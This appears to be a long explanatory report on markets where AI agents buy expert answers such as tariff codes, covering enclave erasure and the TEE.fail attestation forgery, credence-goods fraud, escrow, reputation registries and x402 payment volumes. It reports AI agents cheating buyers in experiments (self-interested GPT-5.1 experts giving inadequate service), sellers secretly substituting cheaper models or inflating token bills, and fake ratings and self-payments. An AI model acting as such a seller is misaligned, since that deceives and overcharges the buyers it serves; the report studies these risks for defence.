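In the Information Bazaar, the market controls the buyer agents, so Rahaman and colleagues could assume that the agents forget. In an open market, the importer would run its own agent and could save everything the copy reads. The seller therefore needs someone else to guarantee the erasure. A market operator could run the copies, but it would then have access to every seller's answers.

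Erasure also has to cover everything the agent derived from the text. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) proposes cryptographic erasure for agents' memory, which generally means encrypting the data and later destroying the key. It cites other work from 2026 on traces that deleted memories leave in an agent's behaviour. Deleting a whole copy of the agent made for one purchase should be easier than erasing a single memory from a long-lived agent.

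A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, could replace trust in the operator. It is the protected part of a processor that *A402* would use for payments. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, enclaves are meant to protect data and computation even from an attacker who controls all the other software on the machine. The chip also issues an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program is running. Before sending the code, the seller can use the attestation to check that the program erases what it reads. Schlegel and Sun cite a test in which this kind of protection slowed Nvidia's AI chips by no more than 7%.

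Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, calculate how valuable a secret such hardware can protect. They divide the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that *k* providers would have to collude to steal it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting each provider's breach, and *C* the penalty. Theft does not pay if the value of the secret is at most

*k* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) ÷ (1 − *p*)ᵏ × *C*

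With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $1,000, the limit is $1,000 for one provider and $21,000 for three. One tariff code is worth far less than that, but an attacker who avoids detection could collect codes all year.

Detection is unlikely if the attacker owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack that uses a device placed between a computer's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that the attack can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, and that these keys can also compromise Nvidia's protection for AI chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says the attack costs about $1,000 and takes 15 minutes. Its author, who works at a company that builds on such hardware, adds that the researchers forged an attestation that passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel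 and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their protection, and no software update can fix the weakness.

An attestation therefore identifies the program but not who has physical access to the machine. An importer with an enclave in its own office would have both access and a motive, since it would recover the cost of the equipment after stealing 2,500 codes at 40 cents each. The seller would be safer if the copy ran in a large cloud company's guarded data centre. But the standard attestation from Google's cloud, for example, does not prove that the machine is in a Google building, so in practice the seller still has to trust a company.

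The seller's agent also has to respond sensibly to the evidence. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models play an inventor's agent and scored how much each disclosed, from 0 to 1, over 2,000 runs. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described no enclave and 0.45 when it merely claimed there was one. A successful attestation raised the score only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09. A dishonest buyer could therefore get most of the extra disclosure by just claiming to have an enclave.

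A successful attestation made Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclose more than twice as much, but made the older GPT-4o disclose 71% less. Bottazzi and Park simulated the enclave and its attestations, so they tested the models' reactions, not the hardware. A seller would do better to have ordinary software check the attestation and release the answer only if the check succeeds.

Some methods avoid erasure. Shen and colleagues propose a platform that averages each seller's claim with its own measurement and publishes the result before any buyer chooses. A platform for tariff experts could publish their scores on hidden test questions. That would counter the lemons problem by showing importers how good each seller usually is, but they still would not know whether a particular code is right. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a seller prove that it has a solution without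 revealing it. These work for formal mathematical problems, but whether a tariff code is correct is a legal judgement.

### What a refusal gives away

Even a perfect enclave has to report whether the copy bought the answer, and that decision can give the buyer useful information. The importer's agent could classify the filament itself and tell the copy to buy only if the seller's code is different. If the copy doesn't buy, the agent learns without paying that the seller chose the same code.

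This would be costly for the seller. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time and the expert 96%, and they err independently and never choose the same wrong code. They would then agree on about 77% of shipments, so the seller would be paid for only 23% of its answers. To average 40 cents per answer, it would have to charge about $1.72 for each one it was paid for. That might still be a fair price, since the importer would pay only when the answer gave it a reason to change its declaration.

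Alternatively, the seller could charge a few cents for each inspection, or accept only copies that follow standard instructions. But a standard copy would lack information about what the importer already knows, so it might buy answers the importer doesn't need.

### Copying and resale

Erasure protects only the answers that a buyer declines. An importer that has bought the code for its filament can reuse it for every later shipment of the same product. The seller that needed 125,000 sales a year to cover its costs would have to get them from new products and new customers.

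A buyer could also train a competing model on the answers. Yuvraj and Devarakonda trained their model on customs rulings. Buying the same number of codes at 40 cents each would cost about $7,300, compared with the seller's $50,000 a year in the earlier example. The copy would probably be worse than the original, because it would learn the expert's mistakes and miss later changes to the tariff. A seller could limit purchases per customer, but a customer can split them among many wallets. A licence that forbids training would help only if the seller could discover the copying and identify the buyer.

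Resale can lower the price even more. Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020) model a seller whose information is worth $1 to each of two buyers in *Reselling Information*. If the buyers can't resell it, the seller gets 50 cents from each. If they can, the first buyer becomes a competitor, and the price for the second falls almost to zero when trading opportunities are frequent. Each buyer would then rather be second, so the first won't pay much either. The seller can still get 50 cents from one buyer by refusing to deal with the other until that sale is complete. With more buyers, it still gets a substantial price from only one.

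The risk of resale is greatest for common products such as ordinary filament, because many importers need the same code. An unusual machine part may have only one importer. A resold code is worth less if it comes without the original seller's guarantee or if the tariff has changed since the first sale. Arrow pointed out that it is most efficient to distribute existing information for free. Cheap resold codes would benefit importers now, but the next update might go unfunded.

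Ali and colleagues found a way for the seller to recover its income without banning resale. The seller withholds the information and first sells worthless tokens to all the buyers but one. The last buyer must then pay a high price for the information, after which everyone else can get it for almost nothing. Buyers pay for a token to avoid being last, and the seller earns as much as it would without resale. This might work for a market report with a known group of customers, but it would not work for a tariff code, because an importer with a shipment waiting at the port can't wait for other buyers to sign up.

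## Keeping experts honest when buyers cannot judge the advice

The importer's agent can inspect a tariff code before paying and still not know whether it is right. Economists call such a service a *credence good*, because the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. In car repair, a common example, a driver who pays for a new gearbox can tell that the car runs again, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. A buyer of tariff codes knows even less, because a wrong code usually works as well as a right one until customs checks it.

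The expert decides what the buyer needs and also sells it, so it can cheat in three ways:

- *Under-treatment* is too little service. The filament needs someone to weigh one chapter note against another, but the expert agent returns the first plausible heading.
- *Over-treatment* is too much service. The expert agent reasons at length about an ordinary shipment that a quick lookup would have settled.
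- *Overcharging* is billing for more than the expert did, such as billing for a large model and running a small one.

If the small model gets the code wrong when the large one would have got it right, the buyer is under-treated as well as overcharged.

The type of price affects which kind of fraud is profitable. A seller with a posted price of 40 cents gains nothing from extra work, so it is tempted to do too little. A seller with a metered price is tempted to do too much, or to claim that it did. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) notes that a seller can overstate the number of hidden reasoning tokens, pad the reasoning with filler, or tell its model to think in as many steps as possible. A seller can overcharge even for visible text. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a provider can claim that its model wrote "Morocco" as three tokens when it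 wrote it as one.

Some sellers already appear to substitute cheaper models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 research papers had used 17 unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5. They tested 24 offers from three of these resellers by *fingerprinting*, which compares the replies to chosen prompts with those of known models. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official service. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly when accessed through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

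A fingerprint is strong evidence of which model answered, but not proof. Resellers that evade regional restrictions are not typical of all sellers, but they may be more like the sellers in an open agent market, since 15 of the 17 were individuals who did not clearly identify themselves.

### What fraud costs in theory

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses the standard model of a credence-goods market. Four experts compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the experts can tell which. A quick service costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while a thorough service costs 6 and solves both. The buyer gains 10 if the expert solves the problem and nothing otherwise, but pays in either case. A buyer that stays out of the market receives 1.6. Each expert posts a whole-number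 price for each service.

With no rules, an expert earns the most by always doing the quick work and charging the thorough price, *p*. Buyers expect this. The quick work solves half of their problems, so a buyer's expected gain is

½ × 10 − *p* = 5 − *p*

This is better than 1.6 only if *p* is 3 or less. Experts need more than 2 to make a profit, so competition brings the price to 3. The average buyer gains 2 and its expert gains 1. Four trades at 3 each give a market income of 12.

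Now suppose buyers can verify which service they received, so that experts have to charge the matching price. An expert will favour the service with the larger profit margin, and buyers can predict which one that is from the prices:

- If the quick service has the larger margin, buyers always get the quick service. At a price of 3, they gain 5 − 3 = 2.
- If the thorough service has the larger margin, they always get the thorough service. At a price of 7, they gain 10 − 7 = 3.
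- If the prices are 3 and 7, the expert earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. Buyers pay 5 on average and gain 10 − 5 = 5.

Experts with equal margins therefore win all the customers. Each trade is worth 5 to the buyer and 1 to the expert, and market income doubles to 24.

Under a liability rule, the expert must solve the buyer's problem but may still bill a small problem as a big one. Buyers therefore expect to pay the thorough price every time. Solving a problem costs 4 on average (½ × 2 + ½ × 6), so the price falls to 5. The buyer again gains 5 and the expert 1, for a total of 24.

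In this model, overcharging only moves money from buyers to experts. Without rules, the market loses 12, all of it from big problems that nobody solves. Over-treatment would waste less, since market income would be 16 if experts did the thorough work for everyone.

Repeating the game for a known number of rounds doesn't change the predictions. Experts have no reputation to protect in the last round, so buyers expect fraud then, whatever the experts did earlier. That removes the reason for honesty in the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first.

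### GPT-5.1 as experts and buyers

Erlei and Meub had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play all eight roles. They either gave the experts no goal or told them to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness towards the buyer, or to maximise the combined payoff of expert and buyer. They ran 50 one-shot markets for each combination of these four instructions and the three sets of rules, 600 in total.

With no rules, buyers avoided every kind of expert except those that maximised the total payoff. Experts with no goal asked an average of 5 for the quick service and 8 for the thorough one, while total-payoff experts asked 2 and 6 and attracted almost every buyer. The total-payoff experts were honest, but a buyer that expected fraud should have refused to pay 6 as well. The buyers seem to have considered how low the prices were rather than what the expert stood to gain.

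Buyers' choices were even stranger when the service was verifiable. All of them came to experts with no goal, who charged 4 and 7, and none came to self-interested experts, who charged 5 and 9. Prices of 4 and 7 gave experts a larger margin on the quick service, and a buyer could expect to gain only 1 from an expert that always did the quick work. Prices of 5 and 9 gave equal margins, and a buyer could have expected to gain 3.

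Liability was the only condition in which all buyers took part regardless of the experts' instructions. Experts that were self-interested or had no goal charged 8 for either service, so they gained 4 per trade and buyers gained 2. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an earlier experiment by Erlei, had a similar result.

Erlei and Meub also ran games of 16 rounds. They left out the liability rule because it had already solved the problem. Self-interested experts lowered their prices and trade recovered, with nearly all buyers taking part from the fourth round onwards. But these experts continued to cheat, and buyers kept returning to them because their prices were low.

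The table compares the fraud rates with those Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) found among people playing almost the same game. "Reputation" means that a buyer could recognise an expert it had used before, but could not see how that expert had treated other buyers.

| Share of big problems that got only the quick service | No rules | Reputation | Verifiable service | Reputation and verifiable service |
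|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no goal | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Reputation and verifiable service both made people more honest but had little effect on GPT-5.1, whose instructions mattered far more. Experts instructed to value fairness or the total payoff almost always solved big problems, and the market earned between 19.6 and 23.5 per round. But the fairness-minded experts gave the thorough service to between a quarter and two fifths of buyers with small problems, and the total-payoff experts lost money unless the service was verifiable.

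Erlei and Meub report that reputation lowered market income from about 15 per round to 10 when experts were self-interested, and raised it from 15 to 20 when experts had no goal. But the drop, at least, probably has little to do with reputation. Self-interested experts always gave the quick service, so each trade added 8 to the market's income if the problem was small and subtracted 2 if it was big. Buyers traded more often when they could recognise experts, so income can only have fallen because more of their problems were big. The published averages imply that 69% of the problems in these trades were small without reputation and 47% with it, although the odds should have been even. The fraud rates in the table are a better guide to the effect of reputation because they do not depend on this mix.

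Trade was also more concentrated among AI agents than among people. Human experts who made any sales in a round had about 1.5 customers each, while GPT-5.1 experts that did so usually had about three of a possible four. A single dishonest seller with low prices could therefore harm most buyers in an agent market.

The experiment used one model, now about a year old, and prompted it to pretend to be a participant. The experts picked services from a menu and did no work. In the repeated games, buyers learned their payoff after every round, whereas an importer may not find out for months, or ever, that a code was wrong. Real buyers would therefore find it harder to punish fraud than the buyers in the experiment did.

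Sellers write their own agents' instructions, and buyers normally can't see them. According to Erlei and Meub, the earlier experiment suggests that disclosing them could help. In it, human experts who wanted to help their customers outcompeted selfish ones by handing their decisions to a language model whose goal the customers could read.

### Checking the answer and the model

A buyer or marketplace can test sellers with shipments that customs has already ruled on. Suppose, as before, that a careful seller is right 96% of the time and a careless one 82%. If a marketplace rejects any seller that makes six or more mistakes on 50 test shipments, it will wrongly reject a careful seller about 1% of the time and accept a careless one about 9% of the time. At 40 cents a code, testing each seller costs $20, which is a lot for one importer but little for a marketplace that serves thousands.

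However, a seller can take special care over test questions it recognises, or cheat too rarely for the test to detect. If it gives careless service to one buyer in ten, its accuracy falls only from 96% to 94.6%. Occasional cheating is also hard to detect when testing for substituted models. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats occasional substitution as the hard case and the economically relevant one, because the seller saves money while most answers still come from the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore also estimates what share of requests a reseller has sent to another model.

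These tests can also flag honest sellers, because two hosts may run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider. That may be low enough to justify investigating a flagged seller, but it is much too high for an automatic fine.

A second opinion checks a particular answer. If two sellers are each right 96% of the time, and they err independently and never make the same mistake, they will agree on 92% of shipments and be right whenever they agree. But sellers whose agents run on the same model may well make the same mistakes. For the filament, the obvious classification by material, 3907, is wrong, so several sellers could agree on it and make the one that correctly chose 3916 look careless.

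A buyer might instead want proof of which model produced the answer. Hardware attestations, which can show that a program erases what it reads, can also identify a model, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this use. A cryptographic proof would do the same mathematically, or a third party could run the request again. *Token Inflation* (2026) recommends all three because the seller does not control the evidence. It also studied three audit methods that rely on the provider's own reports. In the most permissive setting, a provider could overstate hidden reasoning by 1,469% on average without detection, making that part of the bill almost 16 times what it should be.

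Such proof makes the service verifiable in the sense of the standard model. It would expose a seller that billed for a large model and ran a small one, but would not show whether the customer needed the large model or whether the large model's answer was right.

### Escrow and arbitration

In *escrow*, someone else holds the buyer's money until the seller has done the work. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, set out how agents could use it:

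1. The buyer creates a job with a description and a deadline, and names an *evaluator*.
2. The two sides agree the price, and the buyer pays it into a program on the blockchain.
3. The seller does the work and submits a reference to it.
4. The evaluator either releases the money to the seller or returns it to the buyer. Nobody else can make this decision.
5. If the evaluator has not decided by the deadline, the buyer gets the money back.

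The evaluator determines whether escrow protects the importer against bad advice as well as non-delivery. The standard allows the buyer to be the evaluator, but a dishonest buyer could then take the code and refuse to pay. An evaluator that secretly works for the seller could approve anything. An independent evaluator needs the same expertise the importer was trying to buy, and will charge a fee. If the evaluator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim the money after the deadline even if the seller delivered on time.

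Developers in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8183*, have suggested assigning evaluators partly at random, so that a buyer can't choose a friendly one. They have also suggested making evaluators put down a deposit larger than what they could gain from corruption.

In the same thread, *ERC-8183*, a developer described testing an automatic evaluator that consulted Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek about a piece of work. Two models approved it and one did not, so the approval rate fell below the threshold and the evaluator refused payment. A threshold that high protects buyers, but an honest seller may go unpaid because one of the three models was mistaken.

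Escrow also adds several steps to the purchase of a tariff code and gives the buyer little protection in return. A completed job takes at least five blockchain transactions, compared with one for an ordinary x402 payment. If the evaluator rejects the work, the importer recovers 40 cents but not the $50 that a wrong code might cost it.

Arbitration lets the two sides contest a decision, but it is slow and expensive for payments this small. The forum thread *ERC-8004* describes an arbitration service that allows 24 hours for a challenge, or up to 48 when the blockchain is busy. Its developers intend it for high-value computing. The importer's shipment might have to wait at the port for a day, and customs could still find the error months after the deadline for challenges. A human arbitrator who earned $30 an hour and spent ten minutes on a case would cost $5, which is more than the price of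 12 codes.

*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Agentverse, a working platform for agents, had only a single star rating for each agent, with no enforceable service guarantees and no arbitration.

### Deposits that a cheating seller loses

A seller can put down a deposit that it loses if its work turns out to be wrong. This comes close to the liability rule in the standard model without requiring a court. To deter fraud, the expected loss has to exceed the gain:

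added chance of losing the deposit × deposit > gain from cheating

Suppose careless work saves the seller 5 cents per code and lowers accuracy from 96% to 82%, and customs notices one wrong code in twenty. Carelessness then adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance that customs exposes an error (14% × 5%). The deposit for each code would have to be more than $7.14, almost 18 times the price. If customs caught every wrong code, a deposit of 36 cents would be enough.

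A careful seller would also lose money, because 4% of its codes are wrong. It would have to add its expected loss, about 1.4 cents per code, to the price.

A larger problem is how long the deposits stay locked. A seller of 125,000 codes a year that had to wait six months for customs would have 62,500 deposits outstanding, worth about $446,000. A shared fund would need far less. If the seller were careless with all 62,500 codes, customs would expose about 560 errors, so roughly $4,000 would cover the penalties. But the seller would have to keep refilling the fund, because a nearly empty one would not deter carelessness.

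*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing agent economies, uses both kinds of deposit. Each agent deposits 1,000 units when it registers and gets them back when it leaves with no work pending. It also makes a deposit for each task and loses 50 units of it if it does not prove on time that it did the work. High registration deposits keep out disposable identities, but they also keep out honest newcomers with little money.

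### Reputation and false identities

A *reputation system* is a record of an agent's past dealings that others consult before trading with it. Using such a system costs much less than checking every answer, and it can give agents a reason to protect their good name, as the payment records in *Diagon* suggested.

A good name can also be a temptation. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a seller that can cheat once, abandon its identity and start again under a new one. A better reputation brings in more business, which gives the seller more to lose but also more to steal. Gatta and colleagues calculate how large a deposit would remove the immediate gain from stealing, leaving aside future income and the cost of doing good work. As a share of the money that clients entrust to the seller, it is

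(share it can steal − its fee − cost of a new identity) ÷ (1 − cost of tying up the deposit)

Suppose clients have entrusted $1,000 to an agent that could steal all of it. The agent earns a 10% fee if it is honest, a new identity would cost it $50, and tying up money costs 5%. The deposit should be (1 − 0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or about 89% of the money entrusted. A seller of tariff codes holds little of its clients' money at any time, so it could steal much less than an agent that manages their funds.

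Gatta and colleagues also point out that deposits make honest business less profitable, which can lead honest sellers to put less effort into quality. Their model is theoretical, so it shows how these effects interact but not how large they are in practice.

A seller can also use false identities to review its own service. In a *Sybil attack*, one person creates many identities to fake reputation, demand or votes. The seller of a careless tariff service could open a hundred wallets and post a good review of its codes from each, so that an importer's agent sees what appear to be a hundred satisfied customers. The seller could also use those wallets to give a careful competitor bad ratings.

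### The ERC-8004 registries

The most prominent attempt at a public reputation system for agents is a draft Ethereum standard by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*. It defines three registries on a blockchain:

- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes its services and where to reach them.
- The *reputation registry* holds feedback from other agents and people.
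- The *validation registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by running the job again or verifying a hardware attestation.

In the first draft of Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a seller that accepted a job authorised the buyer to leave feedback on it. A later draft still required a signature from the agent's side and limited scores to between 0 and 100. Requiring permission would have made it harder for strangers to leave ratings, though a seller could have withheld it from likely critics. The version now in use requires no signature and has no such limit on scores. Anyone except the agent's owner or an authorised operator can rate it without having bought anything, and the score can be almost any number.

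*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the most detailed study of what followed, covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 until 13 May. The validation registry was not yet operating on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
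| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of submitting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders, and few of the ratings seem to come from customers. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings.

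Reviewers also used the score field in different ways. Some rated agents from 0 to 5, some rated them from 0 to 100, and others entered an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, so a single extreme number can change it drastically. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

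Limiting scores to 100 would stop that attack but not a patient one. To raise an average from *m* to a target *t*, an agent with *n* ratings needs

*n* × (*t* − *m*) ÷ (100 − *t*)

perfect scores. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 would need ten more to reach 90, which would cost under three cents on Base. Most agents had so few ratings that the typical one needed only a single perfect score. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of that rating.

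To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced the wallet that first sent each reviewer money and grouped reviewers who shared a source. A shared source is good grounds for suspicion, but an exchange or a platform can also fund the wallets of many unconnected people. The study's strongest evidence is how few ratings refer to any transaction, which does not depend on this grouping. The study does not establish that anyone lost money by trusting a false rating.

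The registries have grown since. *The Web4 Agent Economy* counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 networks in August. Around the start of December, ASPERN, a little-known monitoring site, reported that ten addresses had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings it had read, and that 92% of rated agents had only one reviewer. Its figures should be treated with caution because its count of registered agents is several times higher than other estimates, but they suggest that the ratings have not become more independent.

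Even a genuine track record may describe a different product from the one on sale. A commenter in the discussion thread for the *ERC-8004* standard noted that registration does not specify which language model an agent uses. A seller could earn good ratings with a large model and then switch to a small one.

### Making false reviews less useful

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends using a median instead of an average, limiting the influence of each reviewer or group of reviewers, and requiring proof that a reviewer paid for the service. Proof of payment is a weak barrier because a seller can buy from itself. It gets the price back, so each fake purchase costs it a tenth of a cent at Coinbase's rate. This would raise the cost of ten fake ratings on Base from less than three cents to less than four. Limiting the influence of groups that share a source of money would help more, but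 a determined seller could fund its wallets from several sources.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting what false identities can take instead of trying to detect them. The system measures one agent's trust in another as a sum of money. Trust grows when a buyer pays a seller and then leaves a good review, and a new payment goes through only if chains with enough trust connect the buyer to the seller. If two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a fraudster, honest buyers can lose at most $20 in total, even if the fraudster creates a thousand identities that all vouch for one another.

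Each payment reserves part of the trust along its route. A good or neutral review releases that trust for later purchases, while a bad review uses it up permanently. In simulations with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. But approving a common payment costs 4 to 21 cents, or 10% to 53% of the price of a tariff code. The system also needs a group of trusted agents to start from, and a new seller must pay one of them a fee to join the network.

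The limit on losses assumes that buyers report bad service. An importer that doesn't know its code is wrong will leave a good review, which will release trust and allow the seller to serve its next customer.

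## How much AI agents buy from each other today

x402 settles payments on public blockchains, where anyone can count them. Grigera Naón (2026) reports one such count in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, found more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, by the third quarter of 2026. In mid-2025 the total was about 1,500. But the number of payments is a poor measure of how much agents buy.

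### Why the count misleads

A blockchain records which address paid which, but not what kind of program sent the money. A payment from a script that fetches the same price every minute looks the same as one from an agent that has decided to buy a tariff code.

One operator can also control both the buyer's and the seller's addresses. To look popular, the tariff seller could put $40 into each of 100 wallets and have each wallet buy 100 codes from it at 40 cents. The blockchain would then show 10,000 sales, and the seller would have its $4,000 back. The facilitator pays the network fees and, at Coinbase's current rate, would charge the seller at most $10.

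Sellers have a reason to do this, because public indexes rank x402 services by number of completed payments, and high payment counts make some crypto tokens more appealing.

### Following the money on Base

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the activity on Base was of this kind. It counts 136.7 million payments between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or 32 cents on average.

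An x402 payment looks like any other USDC transfer with a signed authorisation, so the researchers counted such transfers only if they went through one of 30 known facilitators. Counting all transfers with a signed authorisation would have given a total of $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted such an authorisation would have given $42.3 billion.

Recognising an operator that pays itself was harder. The usual signs of faked trading are identical amounts, machine-like timing and a shared source of funds, but honest agents show all of these too. The researchers checked whether the money ever reached anyone else. They mapped the payments, the deposits that funded the paying wallets, and the transfers that recipients made afterwards. They grouped wallets that shared a private funder or had suspiciously similar addresses, then sorted every payment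 into three classes.

| Class | What the transfers show | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | No link found between payer and recipient | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

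Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other.

The largest internal group belongs to an operator that advertises under the name lnpay. It funded 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to the operator's own address. That address received $415,765, and 98% of it went back to the original funder.

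Ling and colleagues do not accuse such operators of fraud. A company that manages wallets for many customers might move money internally to reflect real purchases that it records elsewhere. Some links between wallets also rest on only one kind of evidence. If none of these doubtful groups are counted as fictitious or internal, those two classes still make up 72% of payments, instead of 85%.

### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

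The researchers could not determine how much of the $44.1 million was independent trade, so they gave a range of $187,861 to $20.3 million. The upper limit counts everything they could not prove fictitious, including all internal payments. The lower figure counts only the unattributed money that reached a seller listed in the Bazaar, Coinbase's directory for agents.

The lower figure may include payments that listed sellers made to themselves through wallets the researchers failed to link, so it is not a strict minimum. It also leaves out honest sellers that never joined the directory. Another reason the upper limit is generous is that payments to independent recipients are not always for services. In October 2025, for example, payments surged when a project called PING let people create its new meme tokens by paying through x402.

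The tariff expert in the earlier example needed $50,000 a year to cover its costs. Over a full year, the low end of the range would cover the costs of about five such sellers, and the high end would cover more than 500.

The response to a small fee suggests that much of the activity had little value to the payers. On 1 January 2026, the largest facilitator began charging a tenth of a cent per settlement, and the number of payments began its largest sustained fall of the period. The fee would hardly discourage anyone from buying a 40-cent tariff code, but it would add up for anyone making millions of payments to themselves. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some large groups of wallets shut down at about the same time, and the fee could also have put off honest buyers of data priced at a tenth of a cent per lookup.

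Network fees for all 136.7 million payments totalled about $355,583, so anyone could have made the same number of payments for roughly that amount in fees. Because network prices vary, the researchers give a plausible range of $96,000 to $554,000.

The growth also came from fewer payers, each paying more often. In October 2025, 175,234 wallets made an average of 23 payments each. By January, only 14,581 wallets were active, and they averaged 832 payments each. If agents across many companies had been discovering a useful service, the number of payers should have risen.

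### Many listings, few earnings

In June 2026, the Bazaar listed 25,163 services that accepted payment on Base. The listings directed payment to only 811 different recipients, two of which accounted for 77% of the listings. Ling and colleagues found that 624 recipients had ever received a payment, 249 had earned at least $10, and only 97 had earned at least $100. The median income among those who had received any payment was $3.96.

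Many of the services also seemed not to be working. The researchers sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, and 474 replied with a demand for payment. Some of the others may have needed a different kind of request, so 474 is a rough estimate of how many hosts were working.

The 40 busiest recipients of payments on Base had almost separate sets of payers, and the typical pair had none in common. This suggests that agents were not shopping around, because a buyer agent that compared experts would buy from several of them over time. It doesn't prove that the trade was fake, since ordinary subscriptions would produce a similar pattern.

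The activity of wallets that paid listed services rose and fell over the day, while wallets in the fictitious and internal classes paid at an almost constant rate around the clock. The simplest explanation is that people start the tasks that lead to purchases from listed services, even if nobody approves each payment.

### How many of the payers are agents

An independent buyer can still be an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) tried to estimate the agents' share of payments for TRM Labs, a company that sells blockchain monitoring. Hodge started with 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million in total, made on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025. Removing payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers left $25.6 million.

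Two tests then gave a high and a low estimate of the agents' share:

- The permissive test counted a payer as a possible agent if it paid through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar per payment and paid varying amounts. Such payers accounted for 7.5% of the remaining value, or about $1.9 million.
- The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in an ERC-8004 registry or to have paid more than one seller. That reduced the share to 0.6%, or about $154,000.

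Both tests probably miss many agents. The importer's agent would fail them if it bought every code from one expert at a posted price of 40 cents, because it would always pay the same amount. Hodge acknowledges that single-purpose agents would look like scripts. An agent that mainly bought $5 reports would fail too. A script can also pass the permissive test if it pays a metered price, because the amounts will vary.

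The strict estimate is close to Ling and colleagues' lower figure, but the two don't confirm each other, because one concerns payers that behave like agents and the other concerns money that reached listed sellers.

Hodge estimates that the agents spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. The number of agents rose until the middle of the year and then fell. Hodge ends the article by calling for better monitoring of agent payments, which TRM Labs sells. That commercial interest is a reason for caution about the article's account of the risks, but a low estimate of the market's size does not obviously help the company.

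### Why the totals differ

| Source | Blockchains | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana | September 2025 to June 2026 | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana, Polygon | From May 2025; published September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis | Base | Mid-2025 to September 2026 | 138.5 million | – |

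The totals cover different blockchains and periods, but this does not explain all of the differences. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives the Chainalysis figure for the end of September, which is less than two million above the count that Ling and colleagues reached in June. Yet Cryptopolitan, a newsletter, reports 8.7 million x402 transfers in a single week of August, mostly on Base, so Chainalysis presumably uses a narrower definition of an x402 payment. The Solana figure is an upper limit because transfers there lack the marker that identifies signed authorisations on Base.

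None of these totals excludes operators that pay themselves. The screened estimates matter more for judging demand, and both are far smaller.

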